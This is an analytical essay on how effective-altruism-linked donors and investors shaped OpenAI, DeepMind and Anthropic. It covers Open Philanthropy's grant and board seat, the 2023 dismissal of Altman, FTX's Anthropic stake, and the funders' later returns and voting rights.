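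Moskovitz supposed that OpenAI could have turned to investors sooner, and it was certainly considering doing so. By its own account, OpenAI realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. In July its research director, Ilya Sutskever, guessed that human-level AI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. The grant was about 0.3% of that sum. According to notes of a September 2017 call, which OpenAI released in *The truth Elon left out*, Musk's top priorities included moving OpenAI from a nonprofit to some kind of corporation. So the donor did not cause OpenAI's commercial turn and could not have prevented it for long.

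But the founders were already short of cash and discussing a company in 2017, and they still didn't create one until 2019. Without the grant, a worse shortage might have made them move sooner, though probably not by two years. In the meantime OpenAI would have bought less computing power and perhaps lost researchers. The grant therefore most likely let OpenAI do somewhat more research in 2017 and 2018 than it otherwise would have. Its effect on OpenAI's later position was probably small, because Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was $1 billion, more than thirty times the grant.

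The grant also came on better terms than investors would have offered. Open Philanthropy asked for one board seat and no shares, while investors would have wanted a share of future profits and probably some control. Even if OpenAI could have raised the same amount from other backers, it would have had to give up more in return. Critics who think OpenAI's eventual commercial form was the real danger might count this in the grant's favour, since it let the nonprofit last a little longer.

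### Karnofsky's verdict and the planned reviews

In January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview published by Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare, but he did not accept that OpenAI had been a net harm. He said it had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place.

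He then separated the grant from OpenAI as a whole, because much of the grant's purpose was "getting to be part of their early decision making". He thought this had brought benefits, but did not say in the interview what they were. His overall judgement is garbled in the transcript, which reads that he does *not* look back on the grant "as one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". From the context, he most likely meant that he does count it among the better ones, but the sentence is weak evidence on its own. He is also not a neutral judge, since he proposed the partnership, sat on the board and was married to a founder of a competing company.

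In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one when the three years ended, before any renewal. It would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and whether the two still agreed about risk. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. This was a loose test, since meeting either condition would be enough. Open Philanthropy did not commit to publishing the results.

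In November 2025 the funder's page for the grant still gave the original case for it, with no review or notice of renewal. A renewal of similar size looks very unlikely, because OpenAI's nonprofit reported only $2.7 million in donations from all sources in 2020, and a few thousand dollars a year in 2021 and 2022. By then investors were funding OpenAI's work through its for-profit arm. Karnofsky was still on OpenAI's board in 2021, so the influence lasted longer than the payments.

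Confidentiality may explain part of the silence. When forum members pressed Moskovitz about the board seat, he was unsure how much he could share "for legal reasons", and added that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes. Because the donor had chosen to exert influence in closed meetings, outsiders could only try to answer the first question it had set itself, whether OpenAI acted differently because of the partnership, from what the board later did in public.

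## What the OpenAI board seat achieved

Karnofsky held the seat for about four years. He left in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI to help start Anthropic. The personal ties that had given Open Philanthropy access to OpenAI thus also led to its director's departure. The terms that Open Philanthropy announced in 2017 had promised Karnofsky a seat and did not mention a successor, but the board soon appointed Helen Toner, whom Open Philanthropy knew well and Karnofsky had reportedly endorsed. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September 2021.

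### The directors and their ties to the movement

Toner, an Australian researcher on AI policy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy before becoming director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chairman, welcomed her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI", and two years later she voted to remove him from the board.

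Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND research institute, joined the board before Karnofsky left, so she did not inherit his seat. Her ties to the movement were at least as close as Toner's. According to Semafor, she was on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions, and in 2023 MacAskill named her as one of the movement's "senior figures". She and Toner were also both on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

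Semafor counted a third director with "deep ties" to the movement, Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. It noted that he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, and had voiced similar worries about AI. This suggests he was a business associate of a donor, but it is weak evidence that he was an effective altruist, and members of the movement's forum disputed the description. Fortune (2023) counted only Toner and McCauley, while Orlowski (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* that the whole board consisted of enthusiasts and that OpenAI had been founded on the movement's principles.

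OpenAI understated its board's ties to effective altruism. Two months before the crisis, it told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists, which is hard to reconcile with McCauley's position at Effective Ventures.

### The 2019 conversion

The board's most important decision in Karnofsky's time was to create the for-profit arm in 2019. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the structure. The nonprofit's board continued to oversee everything, while new subsidiaries sold stakes to investors. Most of the staff moved into one of these subsidiaries and received stakes too. Investors agreed to profit caps of up to 100 times their investment. One partnership agreement put the charitable purpose ahead of their returns, and OpenAI advised them to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The agreements also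 excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, from the commercial licences.

A director worried about safety would have wanted terms like these. Karnofsky may have argued for some of them, but his votes on the conversion and on Microsoft's first investment remain confidential. The terms were also looser than they sound. A cap of 100 times the $13 billion Microsoft eventually invested is $1.3 trillion, so it would have limited Microsoft's profits only if OpenAI became one of the largest companies in the world.

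Open Philanthropy probably could not have bargained for much more control. Musk had given $38 million, more than Open Philanthropy's whole grant, and the other founders still refused to give him control. In 2017 they had discussed giving him a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary and the right to fill four of 12 board seats, with one each for Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, according to Bloomberg Government. Musk left the board in 2018.

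Open Philanthropy may also have known less than it thought about the founders' plans. In November 2017, eight months after the grant, Brockman wrote in a private journal that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to being a nonprofit if it was planning to become a benefit corporation a few months later, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. It is not publicly known whether Karnofsky, then a director, knew of such plans.

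Another test came around 2021, when Dario Amodei and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out. They failed and left to form Anthropic, according to the *New York Times* report *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quoted by Willison. Karnofsky's relatives by marriage were leading the complaint, so he could hardly have judged it impartially. It is also not public whether he was still on the board or stood aside.

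### How the board dismissed Altman

In mid-2021 the board had nine members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and six outsiders. By the autumn of 2023 four of the outsiders, including Karnofsky, had left and only Toner had joined. The directors had been quarrelling for more than a year, partly over who should fill the empty seats.

These departures mattered to Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In October 2025 he testified under oath for Musk's lawsuit (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board had six directors, so removing Altman over his and Brockman's opposition took four votes. Toner and McCauley could not have removed him alone, but the vote would have failed without Toner.

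Sutskever discussed his complaints with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and they asked him for evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He sent the three a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

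On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. Brockman then resigned as president. The board said it dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

Over the weekend executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her answer makes sense because a charity created to make AI benefit humanity has no duty to preserve a company that endangers that purpose, but she was speaking to people whose jobs and savings were in the company.

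Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and assured OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for all of them. By Monday night nearly all of the 700 or so employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Meanwhile, outside investors were withdrawing from a planned purchase of employees' shares, and some considered valuing their stakes in OpenAI at zero.

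Sutskever came to support Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held three of the board's four votes, so they could legally have refused, but on 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

The directors won some concessions in return for giving way. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and when OpenAI announced Altman's return, it promised an independent review of what had happened.

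### Was it a movement coup?

*How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, in The Daily Beast, argued that the dismissal made no sense without the directors' shared fear that AI could wipe out humanity, which it traced to effective altruism. On this reading, they removed Altman because he was building AI too fast. Some evidence supports this reading. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's, and Altman reportedly confronted her about it.

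The directors have given a different explanation for firing Altman. In December 2023 Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission. In May 2024, in what Hetzner (2024) called her first extensive remarks on the subject, she said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events inside the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, though he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company. By this account, the directors fired him because they could no longer oversee him.

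The law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired to investigate, largely supported the directors on this point after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the committee's summary, which OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal and that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons. It found that the decision did not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the board acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

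Taylor's committee commissioned the review after he had joined a board formed to bring Altman back, and only the summary is public. But the finding about motive did little to help Altman, since misleading the board is a more damaging charge than moving too fast. Toner and McCauley were not reassured, and wrote in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

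Later testimony came from people with no known stake in effective altruism. Murati said under oath that Altman told different people opposite things and created "chaos". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that he had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Shivon Zilis, a former director who works for Musk's company Neuralink, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she has children with Musk, who was suing OpenAI, but her account of the ChatGPT release matches Toner's.

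Sutskever is unlikely to have been part of an effective-altruist plot. He thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate", and told Altman at least once that he supported removing her from the board. The complaints about Altman came from Sutskever and Murati, and D'Angelo, who has only slight ties to the movement, probably asked for the evidence.

The best evidence that Altman's dismissal was a coup comes from events the next day. Sutskever testified that Toner told the board about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would run the combined company. He did not know which side had approached the other. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it. He remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly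 because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

The board had lost its chief executive and feared losing its staff, so it had an ordinary reason to look for experienced managers, and Anthropic's founders had helped build OpenAI. But the directors were considering handing the company to the wife and brother-in-law of the man who had held the donor's seat. Even a board with no hidden motive should have seen that this would look like a conflict of interest. Sutskever's account is also not neutral, since he still owned shares in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

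Effective altruism therefore seems to explain little about why the board dismissed Altman and more about what two of the directors were prepared to do next. Critics lose their clearest example of the movement taking over a company. Defenders can no longer claim that the seat let safety-minded directors stand up to commercial pressure, because the directors used it over concerns about Altman's honesty and never stopped a particular product. They could reply that a board that learns about ChatGPT from Twitter cannot stop a product, so oversight had to come first.

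### Why a formal majority lost

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the board's defeat to the company's structure. A young company cannot afford to pay cash for top researchers or enormous amounts of computing, so it offers claims on future profits. Its employees and main supplier then want profit as much as any shareholder does, but they have a power that shareholders lack, because the company cannot run without them. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". OpenAI's founders had designed its structure to restrain outside shareholders, but superstakeholders defeated the board.

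A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so employees stood to lose a great deal if the company fell apart. Microsoft also had leverage. Altman had said earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to leave believable, because they could go without risking unemployment. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

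The chapter presents its account of motives as speculation. Employees may have admired Altman, or distrusted directors who would not explain themselves. In that case the seat gave its holders real power and they used it badly. The evidence of bad handling is strong. WilmerHale found that the board acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders or hearing Altman's side. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. He never checked several of the memo's claims with the people they concerned, and as far as he knew nobody else on the board did.

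Better preparation might have won over some of the staff, and the directors needed far fewer than all 700. But Murati's behaviour suggests that persuasion had limits. She had supplied most of the evidence against Altman and became interim chief executive, yet she testified that she wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". If she knew the evidence best and still thought losing Altman was worse than keeping him, employees with shares to lose were unlikely to disagree. The directors' handling of the dismissal made their defeat quicker and more complete, but to succeed they would probably have needed the support of Microsoft or much of the senior staff before they acted.

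Tallinn drew a similar lesson during the crisis, telling Semafor that it "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. Some people on the movement's forums still thought the original grant a reasonable bet and regretted that its allies had lost the seats. They have a point, because information and a vote had some value while the directors held them. But a vote that a director can use only once, losing her seat as a result, is worth much less than it seemed in 2017.

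### What remains of the nonprofit's control

In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had led the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. In August OpenAI (2024) added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI safety, to the board and its safety and security committee. The new board chose these changes, but the old directors had wanted stronger oversight and may deserve some indirect credit.

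In December 2024 the company next proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would have a "significant" stake. In April 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that OpenAI had used its charter and mission as a facade to manipulate its staff and the public. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that Anthropic, where some of these employees now worked, had the legal form it was proposing. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said in May that the nonprofit would keep control.

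The conversion in October 2025 replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The OpenAI Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the caps in exchange for a quarter of the company. The directors it appoints can still dismiss a chief executive. The board failed when it used much the same power in 2023 against opposition from staff and investors, who now have far more money at stake.

Musk asked a court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and award the nonprofit up to $150 billion. Toner and McCauley testified at the three-week trial in 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On 18 May the jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors never got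 past the first question on the verdict form, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed the purpose for which it took donations.

According to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers presented messages at the trial that appeared to show Zilis keeping Musk, another early donor, informed of the board's decisions after he had left and while she was a director. Directors linked to the movement were therefore not the only ones with loyalties outside the company, though few people described Zilis's presence as a takeover.

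In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee. He had advised Open Philanthropy when it made the 2017 grant, and he led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the committee oversees safety and security across all of OpenAI, but Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

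## Early investment in DeepMind and Anthropic

Investors linked to effective altruism bought shares in DeepMind and Anthropic when each company was new and had nothing to sell. They stood to profit if the companies grew, whether or not their hopes about safety came true. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, got no shares for the $30 million it gave OpenAI.

### DeepMind

DeepMind found its first major backer through the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky. His institute, which later became MIRI, ran a yearly conference on the future of AI called the Singularity Summit, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of its donors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 summit, and by the usual account Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, whose venture firm then invested in DeepMind.

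Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up human-level AI, partly by helping DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the goal seriously. Altman was needling a critic who wants such work to stop, but the point about DeepMind is plausible. In 2010, a company with no product and an aim that most scientists thought fanciful had few potential investors. An introduction to a willing billionaire may have helped it more than another investor's cheque.

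Tallinn also invested in DeepMind and sat on its board for a time. The size of his investment is not well documented. His influence there ended when Google bought the company in 2014, because its investors gave up their shares for cash and lost any say over what DeepMind did next.

According to press reports at the time of the sale, DeepMind's founders insisted that Google set up an ethics board to oversee the technology, and Google agreed. Google never named the board's members, and the board reportedly met once, in 2015, and did little afterwards. In 2019 the Economist's magazine, 1843, reported that a separate agreement would put the ethics board in control of any human-level AI that DeepMind built. Neither company has published such an agreement. DeepMind's leaders also spent years asking for a legal structure that would make them more independent of Google, but the Wall Street Journal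 reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down.

This account rests on reporting about private contracts, so the details may be wrong, though the reports agree on the outcome. The ethics board is weak evidence that the investors had influence, because Hassabis and Legg were worried about AI themselves and seem to have done the bargaining. Tallinn may have encouraged them, but nobody has shown that the board depended on him. Once Google owned every share, no outsider could hold it to the promise.

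### Anthropic's first three rounds

Young companies raise money in rounds named by letter, selling new shares in each at a negotiated price. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares.

Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021, a few months after the company began, that it had raised $124 million in a Series A round led by Tallinn. The other investors it named were Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which has since become Polaris Ventures, according to EA Forum. The $124 million was nearly as much as OpenAI's nonprofit raised from all its donors, and the Financial Times ran the story under a headline about "record cash".

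Anthropic said openly that it would spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing power, to build large AI systems that people could understand and steer. Dario Amodei described the goal as "more capable, general, and reliable" systems, so anyone who bought these shares was funding capabilities research as well as safety research. Anthropic believed that nobody could study the problems of large models without building them.

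Sources disagree about Anthropic's valuation at its Series A. Singh, in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, cites a figure of $461 million from the Wall Street Journal and the data company PitchBook. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, which takes its valuations from the corporate certificates that Anthropic files, gives $623 million, as does the Estonian business daily Äripäev. At the Series A price of $2.57 a share, $623 million implies about 243 million shares and $461 million about 180 million. One likely reason for the gap is that the larger count includes shares set aside for future staff. The higher valuation has the better source. It implies that the Series A investors together bought a fifth of Anthropic, compared with 27% at the lower valuation.

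Accounts also differ on whose money Moskovitz invested. NDTV Profit reported that he invested through Open Philanthropy, but Anthropic's announcement and Forge both name him personally. Anthropic is the better authority on its shareholders, so he most likely used his own money, perhaps through a holding company. This matters because a private investor can keep his profits, while a grantmaker has to put them back into its grants.

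Anthropic's Series B round in April 2022 was much larger, at $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led it, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, along with McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic then had about 40 employees, so the round raised about $14.5 million per employee. The company said it would spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure", which in practice meant mostly computing power.

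Forge puts the Series B total at $981.5 million and dates the round to February 2023. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) gives the same total, but explains in a footnote that this assumes Anthropic sold every share it had authorised. Forge also lists Google's venture arm as a Series B investor, though Anthropic's announcement did not, so Google probably bought some of the remaining shares the following winter. Forge's investor lists need some caution, however, because they include FTX's venture arm among the buyers in May 2023, half a year after FTX collapsed.

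No venture firm led an Anthropic funding round until 2023, when Spark Capital led the $450 million Series C at the urging of one of its partners, Yasmin Razavi. By then ChatGPT had been out for several months and investors were looking for AI companies.

| Round | Announced amount | Led by | Price per share | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | $2.57 | $461 million (PitchBook) or $623 million (Forge) |
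| Series B, April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | $11.23 | $3 billion (PitchBook) or $4 billion (Forge) |
| Series C, May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | $11.23 | about $4.5 billion |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | Altimeter and others | $589.01 | $965 billion |

Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars in Anthropic from late 2023, and state investment funds from Singapore and the Gulf followed. By 30 June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

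### The FTX stake

FTX paid about $500 million for its stake in Anthropic, according to a report relayed by the American Bankruptcy Institute. It bought the shares through a subsidiary called Clifton Bay, Unchained reported. Both outlets date the purchase to 2021, several months before Anthropic announced its Series B, but the price shows that the purchase was part of that round. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold two-thirds of the stake, or 29.5 million shares, so the whole stake was about 44 million shares. At the Series B price of $11.23 each, they would have cost $497 million.

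FTX, Bankman-Fried's company, supplied roughly 86% of Anthropic's Series B and about 71% of the $704 million Anthropic announced in its first two rounds. It put in far more of the early money than Tallinn or Moskovitz did.

After FTX went bankrupt, its estate had to sell its assets to repay customers and other creditors. A group of customers objected to the sale of the Anthropic shares, but the estate reached a compromise with them, and the court approved the sale in early 2024. By then the stake had shrunk to about 7.8% of Anthropic because each new funding round had created more shares.

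The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* describes the main sale, which had 24 buyers. ATIC Third International Investment, an Abu Dhabi company, bought the most, 16.6 million shares for $500 million. Other buyers included the trading firm Jane Street, which spent $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity. The average price was about $30 a share, nearly 2.7 times what FTX had paid and the same as Google and Amazon paid for most of their shares around that time. The FTX estate later sold the rest of its stake.

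FTX's creditors did well out of the investment, but they would have done far better if the estate had been free to wait before selling. At the May 2026 price, the 44 million shares would have been worth about $26 billion.

The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares weakens the common argument that investing in AI companies keeps shares away from people who care only about profit. FTX kept its shares for about two years, and then more than a third of them went to a company aligned with Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. Nothing in the original purchase prevented this. Any investor can go bankrupt, die or change their mind, and the shares can then be sold to anyone willing to pay for them.

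### Why Tallinn invested

Tallinn has said he put money into companies whose technology frightens him so that he could have a voice inside them as a shareholder, and so that his money would replace money from investors who did not care about the danger. He has also openly doubted whether this worked.

NDTV Profit, relaying CNBC, reported that he and Dario Amodei became close through the effective altruism community, that he saw the investment as support for a company that put safety first, and that he did not expect it to make a profit. The claim about profit comes from unnamed people familiar with the investment and flatters him, but it fits his behaviour. In 2018 he had argued that a company with two goals would do badly at both, so he would have had little reason to choose an AI safety company if he mainly wanted to get rich.

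Jaan Tallinn's later record shows his unease about frontier AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to a Mint profile of him. Two years earlier, he had led the funding round that paid for Anthropic to run experiments of that kind. These positions are consistent if he thought a careful company should exist as long as nobody would stop the others. Even so, one of Anthropic's most important early backers was asking it and every other frontier company to wait.

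### Whether others would have paid

Tallinn hoped his money would replace other people's, which could happen only if other investors were ready to pay. If none were, he kept nobody out, and his money just made Anthropic stronger.

The $704 million from Anthropic's first two rounds is 0.5% of the $141.1 billion it has raised in total. But most of that total was unspent. On 30 June 2026 the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by thezvi about the prospectus. Anthropic had therefore spent only about $9.4 billion more than it had earned since its founding, and the first two rounds would cover 7.5% of that.

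The early money did more than even this suggests, because it arrived when Anthropic had little revenue. Notice.co estimates Anthropic's revenue at $10 million in 2022, so the company could not have paid for large models out of its own sales. The first two rounds paid for the work behind the models that later attracted Spark, Google and Amazon.

The best evidence that other investors would not have replaced the effective-altruist money comes from venture firms. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Singh, reported that when Spark invested in Anthropic in 2023, several other firms were more interested in OpenAI. The investment firm Iconiq had turned Anthropic down before putting billions into it in 2025. These accounts describe 2023 and later, when AI was already fashionable. Investors may have been even less interested in 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT.

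The share price also suggests that FTX paid more in 2022 than venture firms would have. Spark and the other Series C investors paid $11.23 a share, the same price FTX had paid a year earlier, even though ChatGPT had changed how investors saw the whole field in that year. But the price may have stayed flat for other reasons. Technology companies generally lost value in 2022, and buyers in 2023 knew that FTX's estate would soon be selling a large block of Anthropic shares.

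Anthropic could probably have raised some money from ordinary investors, since its founders had worked on GPT-3 and were among the best-known researchers in the field. Schmidt, who is not usually counted among the movement's donors, joined the Series A, and Google was ready to buy shares by early 2023. Anthropic may also have chosen movement-linked investors when it could have had others. Dario Amodei said in 2021 that the company was "thrilled to be working with investors that support us in this mission" and expected to concentrate on research for the time being. The list of shareholders alone does not show whether Anthropic turned away impatient investors or could not find any.

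If other investors would have supplied three-quarters of the $704 million, the movement's money still added $176 million, more than the whole Series A. If they would have supplied only a quarter, it added $528 million. Other investors could plausibly have replaced much of the movement's money in the Series A, because the team was strong and a few rich individuals could have supplied the full $124 million. FTX's $500 million was harder to replace. Few investors in early 2022 would have put that much into a company of 40 people with no product, at a price that the market had still not exceeded a year later.

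Anthropic therefore probably had several hundred million dollars more in 2022 than it would have had without movement-linked investors. Without them, it might have started smaller, or gone to Google or Amazon a year sooner and accepted whatever terms they set. Its founders might also have stayed at OpenAI or joined another company, where they would still have been building powerful AI, but there would have been one fewer frontier company. On this evidence, Tallinn's second reason for investing mostly failed. The venture firms he might have kept out were not trying very hard to invest, so his money and FTX's did more to build Anthropic than to change who owned it.

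### What the stakes became worth

Anthropic listed at an offer price of $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The price looks lower than the $589 investors paid in May 2026, so the company must have split its shares in between.

Tallinn's exact stake in Anthropic is not publicly known. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the company's prospectus does not name the technology firms, venture investors and asset managers that hold less than 5% and are not selling shares in the offering. Forbes estimated that Tallinn had invested about $60 million and that his stake was worth about $15.6 billion at the offer price, or roughly 1% of the company. That return of about $260 for every dollar invested is plausible because the share price rose about 230-fold between the Series A and May 2026 and the listing valued the company higher still, although Tallinn bought some of his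 shares in the more expensive Series B.

Other estimates differ by billions, depending on how many shares Tallinn sold. He told Äripäev's technology site in 2025 that several rounds since the Series A had heavily diluted the stake of his investment company, Metaplanet. Dilution reduces a shareholder's percentage but not their number of shares. It explains why Tallinn, who led the first round, now has only about 1%, though that 1% has become extremely valuable.

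Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) put Tallinn's total wealth at about €15.5 billion at the listing, up from €474 million in the newspaper's 2024 list of the richest Estonians. Almost all of his fortune therefore now depends on Anthropic's share price. He still warns about the danger of AI, which counts in his favour, but he would also be among those who lose most if governments seriously restricted the company. His advice on AI policy deserves some suspicion, as would that of any technology investor with so much at stake.

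Moskovitz has reportedly moved about $500 million of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. If so, he gave up the personal profit on those shares, which partly addresses the concern about a donor funding AI safety groups while owning part of an AI company. But the vehicle still gains when Anthropic's value rises, and if it funds such groups, their funding also depends on that value. Neither the size of his original investment nor that of his remaining stake is public.

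Bankman-Fried made no money from his investment. FTX's creditors received the initial gain, and the buyers of the estate's shares received the much larger later gain. ATIC paid $500 million for 16.6 million shares, which would have been worth about $9.8 billion in May 2026.

### What rights the shares carried

Early investors in start-ups usually buy preferred shares, which protect them if the company does badly. According to Forge, if Anthropic were sold, a Series A or Series B investor who had paid $10 million could either take $10 million before ordinary shareholders got anything or convert to ordinary shares and take a proportional part of the price. The shares also carried a 6% dividend, but skipped payments did not accumulate. Forge lists the same terms for every later round, so on these points the movement-linked investors got no better terms than Amazon or Fidelity did later.

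These financial protections did not allow an investor to delay a model or insist on safety spending. Preferred shareholders can also bargain for votes, board seats or vetoes, which Forge's figures do not cover. Anthropic's dealings with FTX, its largest early investor, suggest that it was careful about granting such rights. Dario Amodei has said that he saw enough warning signs in Bankman-Fried to sell him non-voting shares and keep him off the board. FTX supplied most of the early money, so the movement's biggest investment in a frontier company bought no formal power. That was fortunate for Anthropic when FTX collapsed a few months later.

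Moskovitz had an observer seat but no vote. Tallinn had the voice he wanted, in that the founders knew him and had reason to take his calls. What either man told Anthropic is private, and no decision is publicly known to have depended on it.

Anthropic's shareholders were less able than most investors to pressure the company by threatening to sell. According to Notice.co, Anthropic did not allow them to transfer their stock directly, and by 2024 other people were eager to buy. A shareholder who sold in protest would have been replaced by someone less worried about AI.

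According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, ordinary shares now carry one vote each but together have only 49.9% of the votes on general matters, because the founders hold the rest through a special share, and a trust elects most of the directors. If Forbes is right about the size of his stake, Tallinn, who led the company's first funding round, has less than 1% of the votes. Amazon and Google have no votes on their main class of shares, but Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion on computing with each of them and would struggle to run without it. It no longer needs anything comparable from Tallinn or Moskovitz.

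## Who controls Anthropic, and whether its safety commitments held

Tallinn and Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic but could not outvote anyone. In 2023 the founders gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a much stronger power, the right to elect directors. All five original trustees had some tie to effective altruism or to organisations its donors supported. No investor is known to have demanded the trust, so it is better evidence of the founders' beliefs than of influence bought with anyone's money.

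### How the trust works

Morley, Berger and Simmerman drafted the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel and described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They wrote that the founders wanted to restrain the company themselves because laws and customs did not yet restrain AI companies as they do the makers of other powerful technologies. The founders also thought that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales. That belief weakens the restraint, because it lets the company count almost any commercial success as a gain for safety.

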